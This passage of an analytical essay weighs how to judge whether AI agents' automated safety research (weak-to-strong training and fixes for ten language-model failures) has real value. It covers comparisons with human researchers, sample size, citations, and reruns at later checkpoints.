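A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

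The team also tested whether the agents' ideas worked elsewhere. Of two methods found on a chat dataset, one also worked on mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise. The team suspects it hadn't adapted the method well enough. An outside observer relying on citations might have needed years to learn what the team learned from this one test about the method's practical use.

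The August study by Chen and colleagues covered ten known failures of language models. For every failure, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. The team warns against treating this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure.

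Another of the team's tests gives more direct evidence of what human guidance adds. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well.

The protocol's early steps fit the August study well. The agents wrote up each method before seeing its results, and the team then froze the text, so there is a complete list of methods, including the failures. The division of labour is also clear, since people chose the problems and benchmarks, and agents proposed and ran the methods. But the human ideas weren't entirely unassisted, because the researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposals.

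The sample is far too small for a statistical comparison. Pairing the best agent method with the best human idea gives seven pairs, but detecting a doubling in citations would require about 43. Including all 1,601 agent methods would help less than their number suggests, because many are near copies. If uses of methods for the same failure correlated at 0.5, 160 methods for one failure would provide about as much information as two independent methods, and the whole collection about as much as 20.

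Citations would not distinguish the agents' methods from the human ideas, because both appear in the same paper. Many people will also cite the paper as an example of automated research without using any of the methods. An evaluator would instead have to search code and methods sections for each technique, at checkpoints from February 2027 to August 2029.

Anthropic's own use would be weak evidence of value. Anthropic describes the August study as building on the earlier one, but the two share authors, so this is a team extending its own work. Suppose a company wants to show that automated research works, and so adopts 20% of its own agents' worthless results instead of the 10% in the earlier example. Adoption would then raise the probability that a result is valuable only from 20% to 27%.

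Later use could still reveal problems that the benchmarks missed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, which production models go through. They checked that each method preserved general abilities, but could have missed a drop of around 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods. Each drop was within its margin of error, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. So some of the methods probably make models worse at following instructions, and a developer who tried them on a product would have good reason to stop using them.

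Someone could check much of this without waiting for others to adopt the methods. Each method took about 30 minutes to train on one GPU (a chip for training AI), so rerunning the ten agent methods and the seven best human ideas on new models of similar size would take about nine hours. Rerunning them at every checkpoint would show whether the methods still work, even if nobody has cited them.
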